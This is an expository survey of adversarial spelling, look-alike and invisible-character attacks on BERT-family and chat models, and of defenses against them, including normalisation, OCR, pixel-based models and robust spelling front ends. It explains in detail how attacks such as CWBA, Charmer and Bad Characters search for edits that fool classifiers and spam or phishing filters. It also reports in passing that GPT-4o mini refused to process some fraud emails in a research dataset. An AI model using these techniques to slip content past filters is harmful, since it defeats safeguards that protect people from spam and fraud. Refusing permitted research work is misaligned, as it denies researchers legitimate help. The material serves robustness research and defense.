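A single typo in the most important word did more harm than ten typos in the least important words. The first column levels off because the program keeps returning to words it has already misspelled. Typos in random words eventually do more damage because they keep landing in new words.

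BERT was much more fragile when it answered questions about a passage. Its answers exactly matched the reference answers 80.4% of the time with clean questions, 41.8% with a typo in the question's least important word, 35.6% with a typo in a random word and 23.6% with a typo in the most important word. Sun and colleagues don't explain why the tasks differ, but a question is short and may have few words that BERT can do without.

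Sun and colleagues found insertions to be the least harmful kind of typo, whereas Pruthi and colleagues found them the most harmful. The results are compatible because the two studies allowed different insertions. Sun and colleagues allowed only those a typist might make, such as the doubled letter in "applee", which often leave most of a word's tokens intact. The adversary in the earlier study by Pruthi and colleagues could insert any letter at any inner position and keep the most harmful result.

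To check whether segmentation was to blame, Sun and colleagues gave the misspelled reviews to two recurrent networks that didn't use BERT's tokenizer. One typo lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0% in a network with ordinary word vectors, and from 85.7% to 79.8% in one with added character information. This is weak evidence against subwords, because the program had picked these typos to fool BERT. An attack aimed at the other two networks would presumably have lowered their accuracy more.

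### Random typos and the case against WordPiece

In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), Kumar, Makhija and Gupta studied ordinary typing errors. They worked at a company that was building a WhatsApp system to screen job applicants, many of whom made spelling mistakes on small phone keypads. To imitate these mistakes, they replaced a random share of characters with ones from neighbouring keys in both the training and test data.

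Replacing 5% of characters lowered BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.93 to 0.79 on IMDB film reviews and from 0.89 to 0.80 on shorter film reviews. When BERT rated how similar two sentences were, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.75. With 10% of characters replaced, the three figures were 0.62, 0.70 and 0.65. These error rates are high, since even at 5%, more than a fifth of five-letter words contain an error and an average IMDB review contains dozens.

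Kumar and colleagues blame BERT's trouble with typos on its tokenizer, WordPiece. It splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", whose embeddings together represent the word fairly well. But it splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e", and "rathee", for "rather", into "rat" and "##hee". The typo "abd", for "and", is in the vocabulary, so it isn't split into pieces that might suggest an error.

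The researchers tested this explanation, and the results partly contradict it. They replaced WordPiece with a tokenizer that splits text only at spaces, so BERT received the unknown token for every misspelled word. With 10% noise, the correlation on the similarity task fell from 0.69 to 0.41, a relative drop of about 41%, compared with 27% for WordPiece. With a tokenizer that cut words into runs of up to six characters, the drop was 37%. BERT was pretrained with WordPiece, so the other tokenizers were at a disadvantage even on clean text, and the test doesn't show how a model pretrained with another tokenizer would do. Still, the results give no evidence that misleading fragments are worse than unknown tokens when typos are random.

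Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) report in a follow-up with the same main title, *Noisy Text Data*, that other popular transformers (the family of networks that includes BERT) also do badly on noisy text. They extend the tests to finding names, answering questions and summarising.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) compared large versions of BERT and RoBERTa with XLNet, another subword model, and ELMo, an earlier pretrained model that builds its word vectors from characters. They trained the models on clean text and added random edits only to the test data. The table shows how many points each model lost with one edit per text, averaged over seven kinds of edit, including altered capitals and common misspellings.

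| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Judging sentiment | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Finding names | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Rating similarity | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Answering questions | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

ELMo lost the least on every task, although the character-level network had been the easiest to fool when an adversary chose the typos. This fits the argument about options, because extra options help only an adversary who can search through them. ELMo also differs from the other three in ways unrelated to characters. It is built from LSTMs, has about a quarter as many parameters, and started with lower scores. Its smaller losses mostly brought it level with the others. With noise, it matched RoBERTa at classifying questions, with an average of 76.0%, but remained worse at answering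 them.

The sizes of these losses are less convincing than the ranking. In Moradi and Samwald's results, one random edit lowered BERT's score on film reviews by 17.4 points, while Sun and colleagues lowered it by only 6.8 points when they searched for a harmful typo in a random word. Moradi and Samwald's second, third and fourth edits together lowered BERT's score by only another 3.9 points. There is no obvious reason why later random typos should do so much less harm than the first.

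### Getting gradients past the tokenizer

Sun and colleagues used gradients to choose which word to misspell but had to find the harmful typo by trial and error. HotFlip could use gradients for both steps because its target model took letters as input. In BERT, a tokenizer first converts the letters to tokens by looking up strings in a list. Changing "boston" to "bosfon" replaces one embedding with three others. There is no intermediate stage between the two segmentations, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the letter "t".

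An attacker could swap whole tokens the way HotFlip swaps letters, much as Ebrahimi and colleagues did when they adapted their method to a word-level classifier. But most tokens that could replace "boston" are different words, not misspellings of it.

Liu and colleagues solved this problem by replacing only part of a word. Their attack, CWBA (character-level white-box attack), ranks words by gradient and then splits each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if BERT would normally treat it as one. The beginning is the longest vocabulary entry in the first half of the word, and the end is the longest in the second half. "Dallas" becomes "da", "##ll" and "##as". The attack then keeps the beginning and end fixed and searches for a new middle. Replacing "##ll" with "##11", for example, gives "da11as".

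To search with gradients, the program temporarily fills the middle position with a blend of all the pieces in the vocabulary:

v = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V

Here eⱼ is the embedding of piece j, πⱼ is its share of the blend, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The shares add up to 1 and can change by small amounts, so the loss now has a slope with respect to each of them. The program computes the shares with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

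πⱼ = exp((φⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((φₖ + gₖ)/T)

The program adjusts the score φⱼ of each piece, and the random noise gⱼ makes the program try different pieces. A lower T concentrates the blend on fewer pieces. Over 300 rounds, the program shifts the scores towards pieces that cause BERT to make errors. It also penalises pieces that differ from the original in appearance or length. To compare appearance, it draws every piece in Helvetica and passes the pictures through an image-recognition network. At the end, it replaces the blend with a single piece and checks whether the altered text causes BERT to make an error.

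BERT's tokenizer may not split the finished misspelling in the intended places. This happened to 31.2% of the altered words but accounted for only about a third of the attack's few failures, so the attack apparently often works even when BERT receives different fragments from those selected in the search.

On AG's News, CWBA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2% and RoBERTa's from 94.7% to 7.5%. ALBERT and XLNet did no better than RoBERTa. The choice of words to attack mattered most. With randomly chosen words, BERT's accuracy fell only to 54.2%. The attack was even more efficient against name recognition, lowering BERT's F1 score on one dataset from 87.6 to 5.8 with about two edits per name.

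The attack needed an average of 17 edits per news story against BERT and 20 against RoBERTa. Human judges gave the right category for 90.3% of the original stories and 80.8% of the altered ones, a much larger drop than in HotFlip's test. Liu and colleagues report that the attack needed about six queries per story, compared with 319 for DeepWordBug, but this count evidently leaves out most of the gradient steps. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed both attacks on BERT, this one took almost three minutes per story and DeepWordBug took less than a second.

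### Charmer

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues returned to black-box search with an attack called Charmer. It runs the whole model, including the tokenizer, on each altered text, so it directly measures the effect of any new segmentation and works on any architecture. They also tried gradient-based versions, which did worse.

Charmer chooses each edit in two steps. It first tests all 2n + 1 positions in a text of n characters, which are the characters themselves and the gaps before, between and after them. At each position, it puts in a space, or deletes the space if there already is one, and records the loss, which is the score of the strongest wrong answer minus the score of the right one. It then takes the 20 positions with the highest loss, tries a deletion and every character in the alphabet at each, and keeps the single change that raises the loss most. If the model still gives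 the right answer, Charmer repeats both steps on the altered text, up to 10 times, or 20 for news stories.

A 200-character story in AG's News has 401 positions to edit and, with an alphabet of 82 characters, about 33,000 candidate edits. Charmer needs about 2,060 runs of the model to choose one, because its first step narrows down the positions. A faster version keeps only the best position.

The table shows the comparison on AG's News. The last two columns refer to the attack on BERT.

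| Attack | Success rate, BERT | Success rate, RoBERTa | Average edit distance | Seconds per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.85% | 51.21% | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 56.81% | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| CWBA | 86.72% | 81.39% | 15.7 | 174.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | 90.02% | 88.91% | 6.3 | 49.5 |
| Charmer, fast version | 95.86% | 91.87% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Charmer | 98.51% | 96.88% | 3.7 | 8.7 |

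Charmer succeeded most often and needed the fewest edits. RoBERTa was slightly more robust than BERT to most of the attacks, but its byte-based vocabulary gave it little protection.

The attacks ran under different rules. Each used its default settings, so the success rates partly reflect how soon a program stops searching, and TextBugger stops when a text has changed too much. The search by Pruthi and colleagues can edit only inner letters, while Charmer can put any character anywhere. Charmer's most common edits insert brackets, commas, question marks and other punctuation, which are not typical typing errors. These edits are well suited to attacking BERT because its tokenizer splits text at punctuation before looking up any words. A comma inside "charming", for example, turns it into two words with a comma between them.

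Looser rules about which edits are allowed also help explain why studies report such different success rates for a single edit. On short film reviews, one edit overturned about 26% of BERT's correct answers when Sun and colleagues allowed plausible typing errors in one word. The rate was 49% when Pruthi and colleagues tried every inner letter of every longer word, and 64% for Charmer. The studies trained separate copies of BERT, so the rates are not exactly comparable, but the trend is consistent with each additional allowed edit giving the attacker another chance to succeed.

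Abad Rocamora and colleagues also counted how often the attacks on BERT produced unknown tokens. DeepWordBug, CWBA and the search by Pruthi and colleagues never did. Charmer produced them on only one of the five datasets, in about 11% of its altered texts, and its success rate there was still 97.68% after the researchers removed the characters responsible. TextBugger produced them in 17% to 50% of its texts. Subword tokenization had largely eliminated the unknown tokens that the DeepWordBug and TextBugger papers blamed in 2018, but the attacks still worked.

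### What researchers tested on GPT-2

None of these studies attacked GPT-2 with adversarial typos. Moradi and Samwald mention the model in their introduction but don't include it in their experiments. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it only to score how natural the altered sentences were, and found its scores a poor measure. GPT-2 scored "This film is goodd" as far less natural than "This film is bad", although only the second changes the meaning of the original sentence, "This film is good".

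Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, tested GPT-2, BERT and T5 on text with random noise, where each character had a 10% chance of being replaced. They measured how much of its score on clean text each model kept. On film reviews, GPT-2 kept 86%, and BERT and T5 kept 84%. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, GPT-2 kept 97%, T5 65% and BERT 43%. On a related task that asks for a similarity rating, GPT-2 did worst, keeping 52% compared with BERT's 58%.

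Neerudu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 was the most robust of the three models across eight kinds of change to the text. The evidence for this is weak where typos are concerned. GPT-2 scored lower than BERT on clean text in every task, so its scores had less room to fall. BERT's score of 43% is also odd, because guessing on a yes-or-no question should give 50%, and the typos were not chosen to cause errors. BERT may have answered "different" for almost every garbled pair, in which case the score reflects its default answer more than its ability to read misspelled words.

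Charmer fooled RoBERTa on 97% of news stories. This is the best clue to how GPT-2 would fare against an adversary, because both models use byte-pair encoding over bytes. But RoBERTa uses the text on both sides of a word, while GPT-2 uses only the text before it, so the attack's success rate on GPT-2 could be quite different.

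## Look-alike and invisible characters, 2019 to 2026

Readers can see the zero in "fo0lish", one of TextBugger's misspellings, but they can't tell when the "a" in "cash" is Cyrillic, because most fonts draw the Latin and Cyrillic letters identically. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists the Latin a as U+0061 and the Cyrillic а as U+0430. A tokenizer works with these numbers, so it treats the two letters as unrelated characters.

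Such a swap can disrupt a word's tokenization more than a visible typo does. A wrong Latin letter may still form a known token with the letters around it, but a Cyrillic letter usually can't, because subword vocabularies have hardly any entries that mix alphabets. The tokenizer then has to split the word on both sides of the Cyrillic letter. The attacker can also make many more edits, since a short message with thirty Cyrillic letters swapped in looks the same to a reader, while thirty ordinary typos would ruin it.

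### One Cyrillic letter in BERT and GPT-2

Suppose a spammer writes "cash" with a Cyrillic а. The uncased version of BERT, which ignores capitals, first deletes control characters and invisible formatting characters. It then converts the text to lower case, splits each accented letter into a plain letter and an accent, and drops the accents. These steps leave the Cyrillic а unchanged, because it has no accent and Unicode does not define it as a form of the Latin letter. WordPiece finds no entry for "cаsh", "cаs" or "cа", so it takes "c". It then splits the rest of the word into "##а" and "##sh", because the vocabulary contains the Cyrillic letter on its own.

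GPT-2 has no cleaning step. It encodes the Cyrillic а as two bytes, which a learned merge joins into a single token, and the word also ends up as three pieces. The two tokenizers differ more on other character edits. The GPT-2 column in the table assumes a space before the word.

| How "cash" is written | Uncased BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | cash | cash |
| Cyrillic а | c, ##а, ##sh | c, а, sh |
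| Accented á | cash | c, á, sh |
| Mathematical bold 𝐚 | [UNK] | c, pieces of a four-byte character, sh |
| Invisible zero-width space after the c | cash | c, the invisible character, ash |

BERT's tokenizer restores the original word by removing the accent or the invisible character, but it replaces the whole word with an unknown token when a bold letter is missing from its vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer never replaces a word with an unknown token, but it doesn't undo any of these edits.

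*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa classifier that detects machine-written text. The classifier caught every unaltered sample, but it missed 13% when look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text. It missed 41% when 20% were replaced, and replacing more made no difference. The paper attributes the misses to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the likelier cause, because RoBERTa shares GPT-2's byte-based vocabulary, which can represent any byte.

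### Swaps that only look similar

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) compared people and models on text full of look-alike characters. The paper's program, VIPER, gives each character a probability p of being replaced by a look-alike. It chooses replacements without querying the model, so it produces random noise rather than adversarial edits, although the amount of noise can be extreme.

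VIPER can choose the replacements in three ways:

- by image: it draws each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels, treats the 576 brightness values as a vector, and picks from the 20 nearest characters
- by description: it picks characters whose official Unicode names mention the same letter in the same case, such as "Latin small letter a with grave" for a
- from an easy list, which has one accented version of each letter

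Pixel matching misses look-alikes that differ from the original character in size or position. Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, instead trained an image-recognition network on 320 slightly different pictures of each character. Three volunteers accepted 697 of the look-alikes the network found for English letters, compared with 572 of those found by pixel matching.

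Six people with native or near-native English tried to restore sentences altered by VIPER. Even when VIPER replaced each character with probability 0.8, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. They perfectly restored 75% of the sentences with easy accents, slightly more than the 72.5% for unaltered sentences, where they made ordinary copying mistakes.

The models did four other tasks: converting spelling to pronunciation, labelling parts of speech, grouping words into phrases, and detecting toxic comments. When VIPER replaced 40% of characters with others chosen by description, all three part-of-speech systems kept less than 60% of their score on clean text. The pronunciation model lost 40% of its score with only 10% of characters replaced. The toxicity detector lost 30% only when nearly every character had changed, but its score could not fall far because guessing earns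 half the maximum score on that measure. The easy accents hurt the models about as much as the stranger replacements, although people found them much easier to read.

The researchers' own systems for the last three tasks used a variant of the character-based model ELMo, with an embedding for each of 30,000 characters, so subwords did not cause the problem here. Most of these characters appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn what they were. The nearest neighbours of its embedding for "i", for example, were almost all unrelated Chinese characters.

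Eger and colleagues therefore replaced the learned embeddings with the 576 pixel values, so that similar-looking letters would start out with similar vectors. This helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly worsened part-of-speech labelling. Training on text with 20% of its characters replaced was more useful. When half the test characters were replaced, this training raised the part-of-speech score by about 12% of the clean score, and combining it with the pixel values raised the score by about 20%. At the highest noise level, phrase grouping still scored below 60% of its clean score with both methods combined.

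The best defense against the easy accents was a simple rule that replaced every unusual character with the nearest ordinary letter or punctuation mark. It brought the systems almost back to their scores on clean text. Uncased BERT's accent stripping should have much the same effect. Against the description-based replacements, the rule did worse than the combined training on every task except toxicity detection.

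### Invisible characters, reorderings and deletions

Criminals used invisible characters before researchers used them to attack language models. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company found phishers in late 2018 getting past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by putting zero-width characters in malicious web addresses.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied four kinds of edit that leave the displayed text unchanged or nearly so. An attacker can insert an invisible character, substitute a look-alike, store letters in the wrong order and add control characters that display them correctly, or add a letter followed by a backspace. The last two exploit features that Unicode needs for other purposes, such as mixing English with Arabic, which runs from right to left.

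The attack searches for harmful edits using a black-box method called differential evolution. It starts with 32 random sets of edits, combines them over up to ten rounds, and keeps the most harmful ones. Boucher and colleagues allowed up to five edits per text and tested eight models and commercial services. One edit was enough to significantly reduce vulnerable models' performance, and three made most of them useless. With five edits, the attacker could make a RoBERTa model give the attacker's chosen answer about how two sentences relate in up to 80% of attempts, compared with about a third without edits. Hiding the model's confidence scores from the attacker lowered this only to 79.6%.

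These edits differ in size; one reordering inserts ten control characters, while one deletion adds two characters. With ten edits against RoBERTa, the invisible edits succeeded about as often as the visible edits of TextBugger and DeepWordBug, and their main advantage is that readers can't see them.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models: IBM's toxicity detector, a BERT model that finds names, and an emotion classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The researchers suspected that the tokenizers ignored these characters. BERT's published code supports this, because its cleaning step deletes all three zero-width characters used in the attack. The same step deletes backspaces and direction controls without applying their effects, so letters that a backspace should have erased stay in the word, and reordered letters stay in the wrong order. A BERT model can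 therefore ignore invisible characters and still fail on text altered with backspaces or direction controls.

### What Unicode normalisation repairs

Developers often suggest Unicode normalisation, a standard procedure that converts different encodings of the same character to a single form. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, explains the two kinds of equivalence it uses. Canonical equivalence covers encodings that should always look and behave the same, such as é as one character and e followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters with the same basic meaning but a different appearance, such as a circled 1 and a plain 1.

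The normalization forms NFC and NFD use only canonical equivalence. NFKC and NFKD also use compatibility equivalence, so they turn the bold 𝐚 into a plain a and would recover the word that BERT lost. But they also destroy information, such as when 2⁵ (32) becomes 25.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms removes zero-width characters or changes a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, since the two are different letters that look alike. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) lists 36,066 possible substitutions between look-alikes from different scripts, which normalization leaves uncovered, and only 2,645 compatibility pairs.

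Unicode publishes a table of confusable characters, which links the Cyrillic а to the Latin one. It is mainly for comparing names, such as two web addresses that might look the same, and is unsafe as a general cleaning tool. For example, it maps the letter m to "rn", so a program that applied it to every word would turn "modern" into "rnodern". The program would also garble genuine Russian. A filter can avoid both problems by changing only the foreign letters in words that mix alphabets, but Cyrillic has look-alikes for all four letters of "cash", so a version written entirely in Cyrillic would pass unchanged.

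### Reading the text from a picture

Another defense is to give the model only the text a reader would see. Boucher and colleagues rendered each altered sentence as an image, converted the image back to text with optical character recognition (OCR), and passed the result to an English-to-French translation system. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most look-alike attacks.

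The defense lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread them. The test was also easier for the defense than a real attack would be, because the researchers created the altered sentences to fool the translation system without OCR and did not let the attacker search again for look-alikes that the OCR program would misread.

PIXEL, which Rust and colleagues introduced in 2022, draws text as an image and processes the image directly, without converting it back to text. It cuts the image into small patches and learns during pretraining to fill in hidden patches. It has no vocabulary, so a Cyrillic а and a Latin a drawn with the same pixels are the same input. Rust and colleagues trained it on the same English data as BERT and found it more robust than BERT to spelling attacks, but slightly weaker on ordinary tasks in languages that use the Latin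 alphabet.

### Spam and phishing in use

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered text messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the control characters needed to reorder the text.

The researchers then trained BERT to recognise spam and tested it on 300 altered spam messages. The table gives the percentage that it caught, along with results for a publicly available RoBERTa detector and Mezo, a commercial messaging app.

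| Kind of edit | BERT | RoBERTa detector | Mezo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 89.6 |
| Inserted letter | 96.9 | 86.0 | 62.7 |
| Visible substitute, such as 0 for o | 96.4 | 72.7 | 66.2 |
| Invisible characters | 94.9 | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Look-alikes | 41.3 | 17.6 | 41.2 |

The visible typos changed at most one character in each common spam word and left links and phone numbers alone, so the messages still contained plenty of clues. This helps explain why BERT handled them better than the attacks on film reviews. The look-alikes came from a different attack program without the one-character limit, so the gap between 96.4% and 41.3% is not the effect of a single swap.

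The difference between BERT and RoBERTa on invisible characters fits what their tokenizers do. The results for two other public BERT detectors fit less well, because each lost about 20 points to invisible characters that BERT's cleaning step should have deleted. Salman and colleagues don't explain these losses.

Training on altered messages helped most when it included the kind of alteration used in the attack. After training on inserted letters and invisible characters, BERT caught at least 96% of messages with inserted spaces, which it had not seen in training, but only 79.7% of those with look-alikes. Adding look-alikes and the other attacks to the training raised the figure for look-alikes to 99.5%.

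For *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected look-alikes that criminals had used. They started with 262,258 emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022, and found 26,591 English sentences with disguised characters. They labelled the intended words by hand and called this set BitCore. For comparison, they made a second set, BitViper, by using VIPER to disguise the clean sentences from the same emails. They then tested five methods of restoring the original text. The table shows the percentage of words each method restored correctly.

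| Method | Real disguises (BitCore) | VIPER's disguises (BitViper) |
|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alikes | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| OCR, one character at a time | 65.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 50.3 |
| Spelling checker | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| BERT trained to restore characters | 99.8 | 95.3 |

The criminals' disguises were easier to undo than the artificial ones. They mostly altered vowels and used a narrower range of tricks. The table of look-alikes often failed because it lacked many of the characters and mapped each symbol to only one letter, even when the symbol stood for different letters in different words. OCR had trouble with accents. GPT-4o mini's score understates its reading ability, since the measure penalises any change in word order, and the model refused to process about 13% of the full dataset because of its content.

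With only 1% of the real sentences for training, the specially trained BERT restored 97.0% of the words in BitCore but only 53.2% in BitViper. Fraudsters send the same threats to thousands of people, so the training set probably contained near-copies of some test sentences. Text from a new campaign with new disguises could be much harder to restore. Lee and colleagues measured how well the methods restored the text, not how many phishing emails a filter then caught.

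### Digits that chat models misread

By 2026, chat models could often work out disguised words from context. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried to create homework questions that students couldn't simply paste into ChatGPT or Gemini, but replacing letters rarely worked. Both models answered a well-known question about irrational numbers even after the researchers had altered nearly all its characters, which made it hard for people to read.

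Digits were a better target, because the surrounding words don't reveal which number belongs there. The researchers first asked each model to identify look-alikes of a digit and kept the ones it failed to recognise. In one question, they wrote the 7 in "7x" with one of these characters. ChatGPT ignored it and proved the textbook version of the statement, about x. In a puzzle that normally begins with an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a look-alike of 6, but Gemini still solved the puzzle for 8 gallons.

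Replacing more characters sometimes did less harm. When the researchers replaced every 1 in the numerators of a series with the same look-alike of 7, ChatGPT treated the symbol as π and carried it correctly through the calculation. When they replaced only one, ChatGPT replied that some symbols hadn't displayed properly and treated the replaced character as a 1.

Alexander and colleagues report fooling both models on all 69 questions they tried, usually within two attempts and with about three altered characters. They kept trying until a model failed, which took up to 12 attempts. They don't report how often the models solved the same reworded questions with ordinary digits, so some failures may have come from the rewording rather than the look-alikes. The examples with 7 and 6 are clearer because each answer shows which number the model substituted for the one on the page.

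## Spelling correctors placed before the model, since 2019

A front end is a program that cleans text before it reaches a model. If a front end could always turn "beuatiful" back into "beautiful", BERT would receive its usual tokens and the typo would do no harm. In 2018, off-the-shelf spelling correctors undid part of the damage from DeepWordBug and TextBugger, but they did badly on words missing two letters. Since 2019, researchers have built front ends specifically to resist an adversary.

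### How an ordinary corrector chooses a word

*LipSpell* (2026), a paper on spelling correction, traces the standard method to work by Church and Gale in 1991. Given a misspelling x, the corrector scores each candidate word w as

P(w) × P(x | w)

P(w) is how common the word w is, and P(x | w) is how likely someone is to type x when they mean w. Suppose "film" makes up 1% of the words in a set of reviews and people mistype it as "flim" once in every 1,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives "film" a score of 0.00001. If "slim" makes up 0.01% of the words and becomes "flim" once in every 2,000 attempts, its score is 200 times lower, so the corrector returns "film".

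Comparing a typo with every word in a large dictionary is slow. SymSpell, a program from 2012, stores each dictionary word in advance under all the strings that result from deleting letters. It stores "film" under "flm" and "fim", among others. Deleting one letter from the typo "flim" can give the same two strings, so the program finds "film" immediately.

In this basic form, the corrector looks at each word separately and ignores the rest of the sentence.

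### A recogniser that ignores the order of the middle letters

Pruthi and colleagues instead used a neural network that reads the whole sentence. They adapted the semi-character recurrent network, which Sakaguchi and colleagues had published in 2017. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order.

| Spelling | First letter | Last letter | Middle letters |
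|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | l | a, e, f, i, t, u, u |
| beuatiful | b | l | a, e, f, i, t, u, u |
| beatiful | b | l | a, e, f, i, t, u |
| beauxtiful | b | l | a, e, f, i, t, u, u, x |

Swapping two middle letters leaves the description unchanged, so it doesn't affect the network's prediction. But some real words, such as "trial" and "trail", also share a description, and the network has to use context to distinguish them. The network is a small LSTM that processes the descriptions in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews to which they had added random swaps, deletions, insertions and neighbouring-key errors.

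The network chooses from 10,000 words and outputs an unknown token for anything else. The researchers tried three ways of handling these unknown words:

- pass-through, which leaves the word as typed
- a neutral word, which replaces it with "a"
- a background model, which asks a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger set of reviews

The background model was the most accurate. When every longer word contained a typo, it got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word. The best free spelling corrector the researchers could find, After the Deadline, got 11.2% wrong.

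### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

An adversary needs only one misspelling that gets past the recogniser and makes the classifier fail. The number of different wrong outputs therefore matters as well as how often the recogniser is wrong. Pruthi and colleagues call their measure of this sensitivity:

S = E[ #ᵤ(V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) / n ]

Here s′₁ to s′ₙ are the n permitted misspellings of a sentence, W is the recogniser, and V converts its output into the classifier's input. #ᵤ counts the distinct results, and E averages over sentences.

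Suppose a word has ten permitted misspellings. One recogniser restores the word eight times and passes the other two misspellings through unchanged. The classifier can receive three different inputs, so the sensitivity is 0.3. A second recogniser restores the word six times and replaces the other four misspellings with "a". The classifier can receive two different inputs, so the sensitivity is 0.2. The second recogniser makes twice as many errors, but it gives the adversary one wrong input to try instead of two.

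The measure can't fall below 1/n, which makes it hard to compare across types of edit. With the neutral word, sensitivity was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, mainly because a word has only a few possible swaps and hundreds of possible insertions.

The table compares the three versions on a mixture of all four edits. Accuracy is for film reviews after the adversary's best single edit, and all figures are percentages.

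| Unknown words | Word errors | Sensitivity with BERT | BERT's accuracy | Sensitivity with word-level LSTM | Word-level LSTM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 13.1 | 59.6 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |

With BERT, the neutral word beat the background model by only two points. The evidence is clearer with the word-level LSTM, where the most accurate recogniser provided the least protection. That network already treats all unknown words alike, so passing a misspelling through gives the adversary no extra options. The background model does give the adversary extra options, because it sometimes turns a misspelling into a wrong but real word.

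### What the recogniser did for BERT

Pruthi and colleagues compared the recogniser with data augmentation using random misspellings and with adversarial training, two kinds of extra training that had done little to protect BERT.

| Defense | Clean reviews | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Data augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
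| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The researchers suggest that the recogniser learns more from misspelled text than a classifier does, because its training data includes the correct spelling of every word. The classifier is trained with only one label per review, positive or negative.

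With the best version, one or two swaps did not lower accuracy, which stayed at 88.3%. One insertion lowered it to 78.0%. With this defense, one edit of any kind turned about 15% of BERT's correct answers into errors, compared with 49% without it. These results may somewhat overstate how well the defense works, because the adversary used the same kinds of typo that the recogniser had seen in training.

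Using the neutral word lowered accuracy by two points on clean film reviews and by five points, from 89.0% to 84.0%, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The recogniser had replaced some correctly spelled names with "a". A name rarely affects whether a review is favourable, but it can be the only difference between two sentences. Pass-through did better on this task. It kept accuracy at 89.0% on clean text, and after one edit its accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 82.5% for the neutral word.

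### Robust Encodings

Jones and colleagues tested the neutral-word recogniser against an adversary who could make one edit in every word. With the recogniser correcting its input, BERT averaged 78.2% accuracy on clean text and 35.3% under attack, over six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The attack tried only a few misspellings of each word, so the worst-case accuracy was probably lower.

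Their alternative, Robust Encodings, doesn't try to recover the intended word, only the shared code of its group.

#### Choosing the groups

"At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", and "at" and "abet" can both become "aet". If these words have different codes, a typo can change one code into another. The safest solution is to give the same code to any two words that share a typo, but this also gives the same code to some words that have no typo in common. "At" shares "aet" with "abet", which shares "abot" with "about", so "at" and "about" get the same code and BERT can't tell them apart.

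Jones and colleagues therefore balanced two goals. Stability means that a word's typos lead to few different codes, and fidelity means that different words keep different codes. They define them as

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) |B(w)|

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

In these formulas, ρ(w) is the word's frequency and |B(w)| is the number of codes that its permitted spellings can produce. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the word's position and 0 elsewhere, and μ(w) is the average of these vectors over the word's group, weighted by frequency.

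Because of the weighting, merging a rare word with a common one loses little fidelity. If one word accounts for 99% of a group's uses and another for 1%, the loss is about 0.02 on a scale where the group's total frequency is 1. If the two words are equally common, the loss is 0.5.

The program starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that most increases γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab, until no merge raises it further. The researchers set γ to 0.3, which worked best on film reviews. In their example, this kind of balance separates "at" from "about", and only the rare word "abet" has typos that map to different codes.

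The groups cover 100,000 common words, and each group's code is its most common word, which lets BERT use what it learned in pretraining. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, so "aet" gets the code for "at". A string more than one permitted edit from every listed word becomes BERT's mask token, which marks hidden words in pretraining.

#### Checking the worst case

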